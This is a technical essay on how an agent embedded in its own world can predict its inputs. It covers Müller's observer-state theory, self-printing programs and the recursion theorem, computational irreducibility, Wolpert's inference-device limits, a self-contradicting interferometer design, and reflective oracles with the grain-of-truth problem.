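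Weighting by description length gives a different answer from indifference. Suppose there are 1,000 identical patterns and only the oldest will read a 1 next. Under indifference, each pattern should give a 1 a probability of 0.1%. But "the oldest" may be a shorter description than "number 618". If it takes 3 bits to pick out the oldest and 10 bits to pick out any other, the oldest has a weight of 1/8 and the other 999 together have a weight of 999/1,024, so the probability of a 1 is about 11%. Indifference would score better on average across all 1,000 forecasts. That is a reason to prefer indifference only if an agent should care about the average over its copies, and an agent that wants to know its own next input might not.

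Near-copies make it harder to define what the search key should match. One of the patterns might run a faster version of p that always gives the same outputs. A search for the exact program would miss it, and no algorithm can, in general, identify every program that computes the same function. Any criterion between these two requires a choice about which successors or duplicates count as the agent, which the grid doesn't determine.

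In cosmology, the copies may greatly outnumber the originals. A *Boltzmann brain* is matter that random motion has briefly assembled into an exact copy of a brain, with false memories. In a universe that lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, there would be far more of these than ordinary observers. By indifference, you should then believe you are probably one of them. If so, your memories of physics, which led you to this belief, are probably false too. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this *cognitive instability*. The infinite random grid raises the same difficulty, because nearly all copies of the pattern there are chance arrangements surrounded by noise.

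### States first, world second

The physicist Markus Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, avoids the question of which copy an agent is by not starting with an agent in a world. He starts with an *observer state*, a finite string of bits that contains everything in the observer's memory and present observations, conscious or not. The next state is always the present one with a 0 or a 1 added. If the present state is x, the chance that the added bit is b is P(b|x), where P is the corrected version of Solomonoff's M. Solomonoff used such a distribution to make forecasts, but Müller postulates that it gives the actual chances of what an observer will experience. These chances apply even to an observer without beliefs, such as an insect, which will probably experience a fall if it crawls over the edge of a table.

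On this view, several places in a universe may contain a representation of the same state, but the observer is not at any one of them. McQueen and Müller compare asking which copy you are to asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or your right. What the observer experiences next depends only on the state, and continuations that make the whole string easier to compress are more likely. An ordinary continuation fits the regularities in the observer's memories, while the sudden chaos that a Boltzmann brain would experience doesn't, so the observer should expect the ordinary one however many Boltzmann brains exist. Likewise, a pattern that has watched a blinker for a long time should expect it to keep blinking, even on the infinite random grid, where noise is about to overrun almost every copy.

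Müller's central theorem explains why such an observer might nevertheless seem to live in a world. Let μ be any computable probability distribution over sequences. Then, with a probability of at least

2^(−K(μ)),

the difference between P(b|x₁...xₙ) and μ(b|x₁...xₙ) goes to zero as n grows. The proof reuses the inequality behind Solomonoff's error bound, by which P gives every event at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. If the sequence comes from μ, the difference goes to zero with probability one, so under P it does so with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)).

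The distribution μ can come from any computable world together with a rule that tracks one observer's state in it, since the two determine the probabilities of that observer's next bits. Müller calls the rule a *locator function*, and it does the same job as Hutter's s. K(μ) is at most Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant, so the sum that Hutter minimises to choose a theory also limits how unlikely a world is to emerge in Müller's theory.

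Once the chances have converged to those of μ, the observer can predict her next state in two ways. She can try to compute P directly, which no program can do in general. Or she can model the process that generates μ, work out its present state and apply the locator function. Müller considers the second way much more practical, and thinks it is what people do when they infer a tiger from what they see and start running. If the observer calculates the process backwards, she will typically find simpler and simpler states until she reaches the start of a short program, a point Müller suggests she might call the Big Bang.

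The theorem guarantees only a tiny probability for any particular world. If K(μ) is 1,300 bits, as it might be for the Life grid and its sensor, the lower bound is about 10^(−391). Simpler worlds have higher bounds, by a factor of about a million for every 20 bits, but the theorem doesn't show that any of them is likely. Müller does not know whether the chances converge to some computable distribution with a total probability of one, but he assumes from then on that they do. The result also holds only in the limit. Several equally short programs may generate the same μ, so the observer's world need not be unique.

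Suppose Alice has found a world that explains her own states, and it contains another observer, Bob. From her world she can calculate what will probably happen to Bob's brain. But Bob's state is also a string of bits, and by Müller's postulate its probabilities come from P, without reference to Alice's world. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) remarks that the two sets of probabilities trivially agree on the usual view, but that here their agreement has to be proved. They agree closely if Bob's state is much more complex than the shortest program for the probabilities that Alice's world assigns to him. Otherwise they can differ, and Müller calls the Bob that Alice sees in such a case a *probabilistic zombie*.

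McQueen and Müller disagree about whether the chances make sense. McQueen asks what they are chances of. If a self jumps from one state to the next, then after a duplication it jumps into one copy and seems to leave the other empty. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them, and Müller has removed the physical continuity that usually does. Müller answers that "what will happen to me next?" is a basic question that needs no prior account of "me", and that all the copies are equally real. But he concedes that the meaning of the chances needs more work, partly because outsiders can't check them by repeating an experiment.

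The critic also points out that a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of the chaos around it, as an insect's nerves might register the edge of the table. The chaos would then be more likely to come next. The defender replies that random surroundings are almost entirely uncorrelated with the brain, so very few Boltzmann brains would contain such traces. The two agree that an agent can usually read only part of its own state, but they don't settle how it should predict from that part.

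*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) notes that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't prove that a computable distribution generates the physical world, or that a particular way of encoding an observer's state is the right one. The least realistic of the starting assumptions is that the observer never forgets. Each state contains all the earlier ones, so the string grows forever, but an agent with a fixed amount of memory must eventually overwrite something.

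Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, allows any state to follow any other, so an observer's memory can shrink. But the chances of each next state depend on the whole history of states, including those the observer has forgotten. Müller is still looking for a version in which forgotten information no longer affects the chances and similar theorems hold.

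## What an embedded predictor cannot know about itself

An agent that has an accurate model of its world, and has located itself in that model, may still be unable to predict its own future. A model of the agent might not fit inside the agent, a simulation that includes the agent might finish too late, or the forecast might change the event it predicts. These problems are easy to confuse, but they rest on different arguments and rule out different kinds of prediction.

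### Describing oneself

An agent seems to have no room for a complete model of itself, let alone of the world around it. But some texts do contain full instructions for writing themselves:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole of it, including the quotation. There is no endless series of copies within copies, because the quoted words serve both as the instruction and as the text to quote. A program of 31 characters in the programming language Python prints itself in the same way:

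`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The text between the quotation marks is a template of the program with a gap at `%r`. The last command fills the gap with the template itself.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes the trick. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) states that for any computable procedure h that turns every program into a program, there is a program e such that e and h(e) compute the same function.

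To prove this, for any program x, let D(x) be the program that runs x on x's own text, treats the result as a new program, and runs that on the input. Let v be a program that turns x into h(D(x)), and let e be D(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own text, which gives h(D(v)) = h(e). It then runs h(e) on the input, so e does whatever h(e) does.

Now let h(x) be "apply this prediction method to a predictor whose program is x". The theorem gives a program e that applies the method to e itself. In the construction that Wani and colleagues use, giving a predictor this self-knowledge lengthens its program by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the predictor is.

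An agent cannot fit an explicit copy of its whole current memory into part of that memory. Suppose the pattern on the Life grid has 10,000 bits of memory and reserves 6,000 of them to describe all 10,000. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states and only 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ descriptions, so almost all states have no description of their own. Even with 9,999 bits reserved, at least half the states would lack one.

The pattern rarely needs such a copy, though. If it wants to know what is in memory cell 4,072, it can read cell 4,072.

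In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, John Wentworth uses this idea to build a Turing machine with a complete model of itself. The model is a *lazy* data structure, which stores a rule for producing its entries and computes each entry only on request. For example, one line of code can define a list of all the even numbers.

At every step the machine receives a few input bits and a few random bits, and outputs a few bits. The head's next state depends on its present state, the symbol under it and the incoming bits. A square of the tape can change only when the head is on it, and the output depends only on the head. Each of these rules gives a local probability, and multiplying these over all steps gives the probability of any complete history. A model of the rest of the world can supply the inputs, as long as those inputs depend only on earlier outputs.

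These equations describe an infinite history but fit on a finite piece of tape. The self-printing trick lets the machine's starting tape hold a description of itself, including the equations. The machine can then compute probabilities about itself as it would about anything else.

An embedded predictor may be unable to answer some questions about its own output. Suppose a machine outputs 00 while it is working, 10 when its answer is 0, and 11 when its answer is 1. It is programmed to work out the less likely value of its own first answer, and to give that value as its answer. The computation might never finish, in which case there is no first answer to find, even for an outside observer with unlimited computing power. Wentworth therefore attributes the problem to the question, not the model. A question about a particular step, such as "What will my output be at step 500?", does have a definite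 answer, but the machine may need more than 500 steps to find it.

### Finishing before the event

Suppose the pattern tries to predict the state of its own memory at step 1,000 by simulating the grid from step 0, and each simulated step takes ten real ones. At real step 1,000, the simulation has only reached step 100. The simulated pattern is running its own simulation, which has reached step 10, and the simulation inside that one has reached step 1. The outermost simulation reaches step 1,000 at real step 10,000. A faster pattern would finish sooner, but the simulation can never get ahead of the grid as long as each simulated step takes at least one real step.

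To predict an input before it arrives, an embedded predictor needs a shortcut that skips some of the steps of the computation, and no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a method could predict, in well under T steps, what any program will output at step T. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that runs this method on its own code, waits until step T, and outputs the opposite of the prediction, so the method is wrong about that program.

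This proves only that every shortcut fails in at least one case. If the pattern's program contains the instruction "from step 1,000 on, output 0", for example, and nothing can interfere, the pattern can predict its outputs after that step just by reading the instruction.

*Computational irreducibility* is Stephen Wolfram's term for the lack of a shortcut. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) reports his original definition, under which a system is irreducible if the only way to know its state at step n is to go through the n − 1 steps before it. The paper argues that this definition is too fragile, because a system would no longer count as irreducible if we could also reach its state at step n through n − 1 slightly different steps, even though doing so would save no time.

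*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) points out that a computation might avoid passing through a system's earlier states and still take as long as the system does. Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) proves that if every computation of step n has to follow the same path as the simulation, under their more robust definition, then none can be faster than the simulation. An agent with a deadline only needs to know how long the computation takes.

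Some systems, such as a blinker or a glider on an otherwise empty grid in Conway's Game of Life, can be predicted without simulating every step. After four million steps, the glider will have moved a million cells diagonally.

The four-bit shift register has a shortcut too. Using its rule, s(t+4) = s(t+1) XOR s(t), three times gives

s(t+8) = s(t+5) XOR s(t+4) = [s(t+2) XOR s(t+1)] XOR [s(t+1) XOR s(t)].

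The two copies of s(t+1) cancel, which leaves s(t+8) = s(t+2) XOR s(t). Repeating the calculation gives s(t+16) = s(t+4) XOR s(t), and each further repetition doubles the distances again. The same doubling works for longer linear registers, so about 20 doublings reach a reading a million steps ahead.

In Rule 90, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours at every step. Two steps ahead, a cell is the XOR of the cells two places away on either side, because its own present value enters twice and cancels. The same cancellation occurs each time the number of steps doubles, so the cell's state 1,048,576 (2^20) steps ahead is the XOR of just two cells in the present row.

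In Life, neighbouring cells don't combine by simple XOR. Life can also run any program, so no shortcut can cover all its starting patterns. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) describes Wolfram's principle that most non-trivial systems take roughly as many steps to simulate as they take to run. This broad generalisation is hard to prove for any particular system. The paper also cites Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every algorithm that solves them there is a significantly faster one. For such problems, there is no best possible method to compare a simulation with.

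A definition of computational irreducibility can't replace running time with program length. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) defines a process as irreducible if, for almost all inputs, the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of its output given its input is at least its running time minus a constant. No process can satisfy this for long runs. The program that carries out the process describes the output given the input, so the complexity can't exceed the program's length by more than a constant, while the running time can grow without limit.

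Azadi also argues that a truly autonomous system must give rise to undecidable questions about its future behaviour, which means that no algorithm can answer them all correctly. Typical undecidable questions are about whether something will *ever* happen. In a computable world without random bits, someone outside it with enough time can always find the reading at a given step by running the world up to that step, but the pattern doesn't have enough time to do this.

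### A register that contradicts the forecast

More memory and faster computation don't always help. Suppose the pattern has to write its forecast of the next reading, 0 or 1, in a memory cell called F. A wire connects F to the register, which now ignores its usual rule and chooses the reading according to what is in F. There are only four ways in which the reading can depend on the forecast:

| What the register does | Reading after a forecast of 0 | Reading after a forecast of 1 | Correct forecasts |
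|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always sends 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the forecast | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Sends the opposite | 1 | 0 | Neither |

In the last case, even a perfect model of the register and unlimited time don't help the pattern. Someone outside the grid who can see F will always predict the reading correctly.

The pattern can do the same if it keeps its real forecast outside F. It writes 0 in F, works out that the register will send a 1, and stores a 1 in another cell, G, that nothing else on the grid reads. In a reasonable sense the pattern now knows its next reading, but it can't store that forecast in F, the cell the register reads. If the wire led from G instead, the pattern could keep its real forecast in F.

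To guarantee a wrong forecast, the register must also reverse the forecast it reads, because a register that copies it makes every forecast correct. Between these extremes, a predictor can often account for the effects of its own forecast. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future can't allow for that person learning of it. He points to adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations, which are standard engineering methods for choosing actions based on their effects.

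### Inference devices

David Wolpert's theorems make the contradiction precise without assuming anything about how the predictor works. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. The predictor is part of every history u, so u determines everything about it. Wolpert defines an *inference device* as a pair of functions on U. The setup function X(u) gives the device's configuration, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

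Now let Γ(u) be the quantity to predict, which must have at least two possible values. The device *infers* Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

The device must therefore have, for every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", a setup that guarantees the right answer.

The smallest example in Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has three histories:

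| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Target Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Setup 1 can be used to answer "Is Γ equal to 1?", since the device outputs yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 can be used to answer "Is Γ equal to 2?", but the device's output of no is right only because this setup occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1. The definition counts answers that are right by accident, which strengthens an impossibility proof but weakens a claim that a device can infer something.

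The *first demon theorem* is that no device infers every function. To prove it, let the target function Γ be the negation of the device's own conclusion Y, so Γ(u) = −Y(u). If the device inferred Γ, some setup would guarantee the right answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?". In any history with that setup, Y(u) would be 1 exactly when Γ(u) is 1, which is exactly when Y(u) is −1. No history can satisfy this, so the device doesn't infer Γ.

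In Pierre-Simon Laplace's thought experiment, a demon knows every force and position in the universe and can therefore calculate the whole future. Wolpert gives a question that the demon can't answer correctly, even in a deterministic universe. Let H be the set of all states that the laws of physics allow at noon if the demon is answering yes at eleven o'clock. Earlier that morning, someone asks the demon whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If the demon answers yes at eleven, the universe will be inside H at noon, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside H.

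If Laplace builds a second demon to answer the questions his first one can't, it may well succeed. But the two demons together form a larger device, and there is some question that this device can't answer.

The theorem also covers devices more powerful than any Turing machine and devices whose input already contains the right answer. For example, someone could correctly tell the pattern with the contrary register that the next reading will be 1, but only in a history where the pattern then writes 0 in F.

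In an early version of this work, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, Wolpert concludes that no physical computer can be assured of "processing information faster than the universe does". His proof is a physical version of the liar paradox and holds even for infinitely fast computers, so despite that wording, it can't be used to work out how long an ordinary simulation takes.

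### Two devices that try to predict each other

Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. His *second demon theorem* states that at most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other's conclusion.

Suppose two distinguishable devices could each infer the other's conclusion. The first would have a setup in which it correctly answers "Is the other's conclusion yes?", so Y₁ = Y₂ in every history with that setup. The second would have a setup in which it correctly answers "Is the other's conclusion no?", so Y₂ = −Y₁ in every history with that setup. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

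Wolpert illustrates this with a rectangular grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each position, each with its spin up or down. A history is one position on the grid together with the two spins there. The purple device's setup is the row and its conclusion is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setup is the column and its conclusion is the yellow spin. To infer the yellow spin, the purple device needs one row where the two spins always match and another where they never do. To infer the purple spin, the yellow device needs two such columns. The devices can't both succeed, because the row where the spins always match crosses the column where they never match, and the two spins at that position can't both match and differ.

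One of the two may still infer the other. In any set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. This limit requires distinguishability, because two devices can infer each other if the setup of one restricts the setup of the other.

### How much the theorems exclude

The first demon theorem holds in every universe, but the question it uses may not be interesting. "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" amounts to asking the demon whether it will answer no, though it is worded as a question about physics. Nothing in the world has to react to the answer. The theorem becomes a problem for an agent that predicts its inputs only if a reading depends on the agent's conclusion in a way that contradicts it, as the readings from the rewired register do.

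Wolpert remarks that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because we usually want to predict particular things, not everything. He proves that for any single function there is a device that infers it. But a device in his framework is just a pair of functions on the set of histories, so the proof doesn't show how to build one or whether the laws of physics allow it.

The theorems also concern guarantees. If a pattern's register reverses only one forecast in a thousand and is otherwise predictable, the pattern can still be right 99.9% of the time.

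Wolpert gives an example, with probabilities assigned to histories, in which two distinguishable devices can infer each other almost perfectly. Each device has one setup for answering whether the other's conclusion is yes and another for answering whether it is no. Suppose that both devices answer the first question with a probability of 94%, and that each of the other three combinations has a probability of 2%. When both answer the first question, their conclusions agree and both are right. Otherwise their conclusions differ, so a device answering the first question is wrong and one answering the second is right. Each device is therefore right 97.9% of the time when it answers the first question, and always right when it answers the second. Making the other three combinations rarer brings the accuracy as close to 100% as we like.

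If the devices choose their questions independently, the limit is much stricter. Wolpert scores a device 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. The score is an average over the questions, using the device's best setup for each one. If each device has two equally likely setups, the product of their scores is at most ¼. For example, both can score ½ by always answering one question correctly and guessing the other, which makes each right 75% of the time on average.

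The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how often the conflict comes up. An agent will predict badly in a world designed to contradict its forecasts, but the theorem may not noticeably reduce its accuracy if those forecasts hardly affect its sensor.

### An experiment designed to contradict its predictor

Wani and colleagues describe how an engineer could build such a conflict into the control system of a quantum experiment. Their theorem applies to any deterministic predictor A that always produces its forecast by a known deadline. The control system must be able to run A on a description of an experiment and use the first bit of A's output to choose a setting before that same experiment ends. There is then an experiment whose recorded bit is always the opposite of A's forecast for it.

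The recursion theorem provides the experiment with its own description. The controller gives this description to A, waits for the forecast b, and sets the result to 1 − b. It then reverses its internal calculations to clear its working memory, so only the result remains for the final measurement.

The proposed hardware is a Mach-Zehnder interferometer, in which a half-silvered mirror gives a single photon two possible paths and a second half-silvered mirror recombines them. The controller can shift the phase of the light on one path by an angle φ. In the ideal case, the photon reaches the first detector with probability cos²(φ/2), and the second otherwise. A shift of 0 therefore always sends it to the first detector, and a shift of π always sends it to the second. The controller sets the shift to π if A predicts the first detector and to 0 if A predicts the second.

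The controller has to finish before the photon reaches the phase shifter. If it needed a microsecond in total, the photon would have to travel through about 200 metres of optical fibre. Wani and colleagues also derive a limit on errors. At most about 1.3% of the accepted runs would fail to contradict the forecast, given 98% interference contrast, a phase error of 0.1 radians, detectors that catch half the photons, and one false click per 10,000 runs in each detector.

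The paper contains a proof and an experimental design, but nobody has run the experiment. The paper acknowledges that the contradiction doesn't require quantum mechanics, because an ordinary reversible computer would be enough. The photon serves the same purpose as the rewired register on the Life grid.

The theorem is also strictly about the worst case. It supplies at least one specially built experiment for each predictor, and the predictor may still be highly accurate on nearly all others. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't avoid the contradiction here, because the controller waits for the bit that the predictor actually produces and then reverses it. (This assumes that the forecast has to be a single bit.)

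Wani and colleagues propose a *Gödel-safe* architecture, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It blocks any path from the description of the running experiment, through the predictor, to a setting that can affect the result of the same run. The system may still log its self-analysis, use it to configure later runs, and react to its sensors as usual. But it is less flexible, because it can't, for example, adjust its own schedule in the middle of a run. The existing demonstrations of real-time quantum error correction that they discuss already meet the condition, because the programs that choose the corrections don't have access to their own descriptions. The danger they describe applies to future designs that do.

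Wani and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the condition. One of them, keeping the description in a separate memory that the predictor can't read, looks too weak by itself. A program that carries a quotation of itself, like the 31-character one, can reconstruct its own description without reading that memory. They do add that any safeguard must prevent every experiment from running the predictor on its own description. For the same reason, cutting the wire from F to the register on the Life grid might not be enough. If the register has a copy of the pattern's program and memory, and can run it fast enough, it can work out what the pattern will write in F and still send the opposite.

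## Forecasts that stay correct when the world reacts to them

The contrary register on the Life grid reads the pattern's forecast in cell F and sends the opposite, so a forecast of 0 or 1 is always wrong. This is the kind of conflict that Wolpert's theorems use. A correct forecast may exist, however, if F can hold a probability. Let q be the probability of a 1 that the pattern writes in F, and let r(q) be the probability that the register then sends a 1. The forecast is correct if

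r(q) = q.

The register can still make every forecast wrong. Suppose it sends a 1 whenever the forecast q is below one half, and a 0 otherwise. A forecast below one half would then have to equal 1 to be correct, and any other forecast would have to equal 0.

The register can make every forecast q wrong only if it has the exact value of q and its probability of sending a 1, r(q), jumps as q changes. Suppose instead that r(q) falls steadily from 1 at q = 0.69 to 0 at q = 0.71. A forecast of about 0.696 is then correct, because the register responds to it by sending a 1 about 69.6% of the time. If r(q) has no jumps, at least one forecast is always correct. The difference r(q) − q is at least 0 when q is 0 and at most 0 when q is 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere.

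If the response jumps at one half, the register can fill the gap by tossing a fair coin when q is exactly one half. Then r(½) = ½, so one half is a correct forecast. It is correct only as a probability, since a pattern that has to guess the reading will still be wrong half the time. Someone designing a register to contradict the pattern would also have no reason to include the coin toss.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

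*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) moves the coin toss from the register to the device that supplies the forecast. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a machine's questions in a single step. This one is asked whether a machine M outputs 1 with a probability above some fraction p, and it answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may toss coins and query the same oracle, even about itself.

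For machines that are certain to output a 0 or a 1, the oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always 1 |
| Below p | Always 0 |
| Exactly p | Either, at random with any odds |

Each query gets its own independent toss.

Let R be a register that queries the oracle about whether R outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. R can contain its own description by the recursion theorem. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1. R outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

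If a were below ½, R would send a 1 more than half the time. The oracle would then have to answer 1 every time, making a equal to 1, which is a contradiction. If a were above ½, R would send a 1 less than half the time, and a would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction. So a must be ½. R then sends a 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random. Every reflective oracle therefore has to answer this question with a fair coin. For a register that uses a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives a = 0.3, and the register sends a 1 70% of the time.

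The pattern can find R's probability by querying different values of p and halving the range each time. The answer for ½ is random. If it is 1, the pattern continues with ¾, ⅝ and 9/16, gets 0 each time, and approaches ½ from above. If the first answer is 0, it approaches ½ from below. Ten queries narrow the range to a width of 1/1,024. The pattern never has to simulate R, so it avoids an endless series of simulations within simulations.

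The register can do the same, but it can't make the forecast wrong. Neither machine can establish that the probability is exactly one half, and the pattern has no access to the answer the register got, because each machine's query gets its own coin toss.

Machines that may run forever need a further rule. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5, but any answer is allowed in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the oracle has one cut-off for each machine and may randomise only there. If the cut-off is 0.42, the oracle treats the machine as if it output 1 with probability 0.42 and 0 with probability 0.58. This divides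 the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. The same kind of missing probability makes Solomonoff's M add up to less than 1.

### Why such an oracle exists

The rules have to hold for all machines at once, even though the machines query the oracle about one another. The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues starts with two infinite tables. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the second gives a supposed probability that each machine outputs 1. Most pairs of tables are inconsistent, so the proof defines how to correct them.

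Correcting the first table means comparing each p with the entry for M in the second. The corrected answer is 1 if M's entry is above p, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. Correcting the second table means looking one step ahead in each machine's computation. A machine that stops with output 1 gets the entry 1. A machine that tosses a coin gets the average of the entries for the two states it could reach. A machine that queries the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by the first table. If a pair of tables is one of its own corrections, the first table describes a reflective oracle.

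An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. Among other conditions, the theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted corrections is permitted, and that any limit of permitted corrections is permitted. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, its answer would jump from 0 to 1 there, and the second condition could fail. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at the threshold fills the gap, as the coin toss did for the register.

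This proof gives no way to calculate the answers. For some finite sets of questions, though, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem into finding a *Nash equilibrium* of a game, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose there are n questions, and each machine they concern asks at most B questions, all from the same set. Then any Nash equilibrium of a certain game with n(2B + 1) players gives suitable answers. The register's single question leads to a game with three players.

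### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Solomonoff's error bound requires the true world to be among the predictor's hypotheses. This condition, called the grain of truth, is hard to meet when the world contains the predictor, because a mixture of many machines usually needs more computing power than any one of them.

The same difficulty arises in small cases. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. In one set of strategies, each strategy cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best response is also in the set. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's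 last move, can put the best response outside the set.

Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all probabilistic machines that can query one reflective oracle. The oracle fills in the probabilities of machines that may never stop. A mixture of these machines can get the probabilities it needs from the oracle, so a suitable version of the mixture is itself one of the machines. They also show that the best strategy for a predictor with these hypotheses is in the same class, so two such predictors can each have a grain of truth about the other.

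With Solomonoff's weights, the mixture has the same kind of error bound as Solomonoff's predictor. If the grid, the register and the pattern's program together take 2,000 bits to describe, the pattern's total expected squared error is at most about 693 plus a constant, even though the register reacts to the pattern's forecasts. This only works if the world gives the pattern access to the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an agent in a cellular automaton whose laws refer to the oracle, unlike those of ordinary Life.

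Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the grain-of-truth condition in 1993. They proved that if players in a repeated game meet it and act on their beliefs, they end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. Later theorems seemed to show that hardly any interesting class of strategies could meet the condition. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes roughly that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomised one would make with some minimum probability.

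Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class violates this assumption, using a strategy much like the contrary register. The machines are listed as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. At step t, the strategy queries the oracle for what Tₜ would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, so at step t it makes a move to which the contrary strategy gives a probability of zero.

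The 2025 paper also corrects the 2016 paper, which treated Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result as an immediate consequence but didn't construct the class of strategies that the result needs. The 2025 paper constructs this class and proves the convergence. One example is *matching pennies*, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two Bayesian players who care mainly about the next round will eventually choose heads and tails about equally often, because each would exploit any pattern in the other's choices.

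### Answers that converge without a deadline

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce provisional answers that converge to the oracle's.

Their program lists all the questions and searches for consistent answers in stages. At stage k, it considers the first k questions and allows only probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k), so at stage 10 the answers are multiples of 1/1,024. It checks a set of answers by running each relevant machine for k steps. If the answers pass, the next stage adds a question and doubles the precision, changing the earlier answers only slightly. If no extension passes, the program goes back and tries a different set.

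The program returns to each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually converges. But no one can tell from a provisional answer whether the program will later go back and replace it. The pattern might receive an answer of 0.98 for a billion steps before the program replaces it.

No program can calculate a time by which the answers are always good. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer to any question to within ⅓. A register could run this program on the question of whether the register itself outputs 1 with a probability above one half, then output the opposite. The register uses no coin tosses and always finishes, so its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, and the oracle's answer must be 0 or 1 as well. An accuracy of ⅓ is enough to distinguish 0 from 1, so the register would always contradict the correct answer about its own output, which is impossible.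 Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that a reflective oracle can't decide which programs eventually stop.

On an ordinary Life grid, the pattern can use only provisional answers, which lack the oracle's protection against a world that reacts to them. If the pattern runs the search for a million steps and writes down the result, a register can run the same search for just as long, get the same number, and switch its response abruptly at one half. No forecast is correct in that case. The approximations converge to an oracle that would forecast the register correctly, but at any given time the register can calculate the current approximation.

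### Which oracle to share

The rules don't determine a unique oracle. Suppose a different register queries the oracle about whether the register itself will send 1 with a probability above one half, and then sends the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the register always sends 1, so the answer is consistent. Always answering 0 is also consistent, as is answering by a fair coin toss. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with rational-valued payoffs corresponds to some reflective oracle.

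If the pattern consults an oracle that returns 1 while the register consults one that returns 0, the pattern starts with the wrong forecast. It can recover because the register sends only 0s, and every reflective oracle's class contains a hypothesis that predicts only 0s. Wyeth and colleagues prove that each class contains every distribution that an ordinary program can estimate to any chosen accuracy. It is an open question whether the classes share any other distributions.

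The recovery isn't guaranteed when the readings depend on the other oracle in a more complicated way. An oracle can assign arbitrary probabilities to the output of a machine that never stops, so for any distribution, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it available. But no single oracle makes all of them available, because there are only countably many machines. A world that uses one oracle may therefore lie outside the hypotheses of a predictor that uses another.

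Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, although their results for several players depend on this assumption. They find it more reasonable when a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its world, and they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) suggests that an agent playing against copies of itself should probably have a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but Wyeth had not yet studied what this would involve.

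### An inductor that its own hypotheses can call

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces the *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture of machines that can call the mixture itself. It does not use a separate device to answer questions about all machines. Its forecast must equal the weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts, but some of those hypotheses depend on its forecast.

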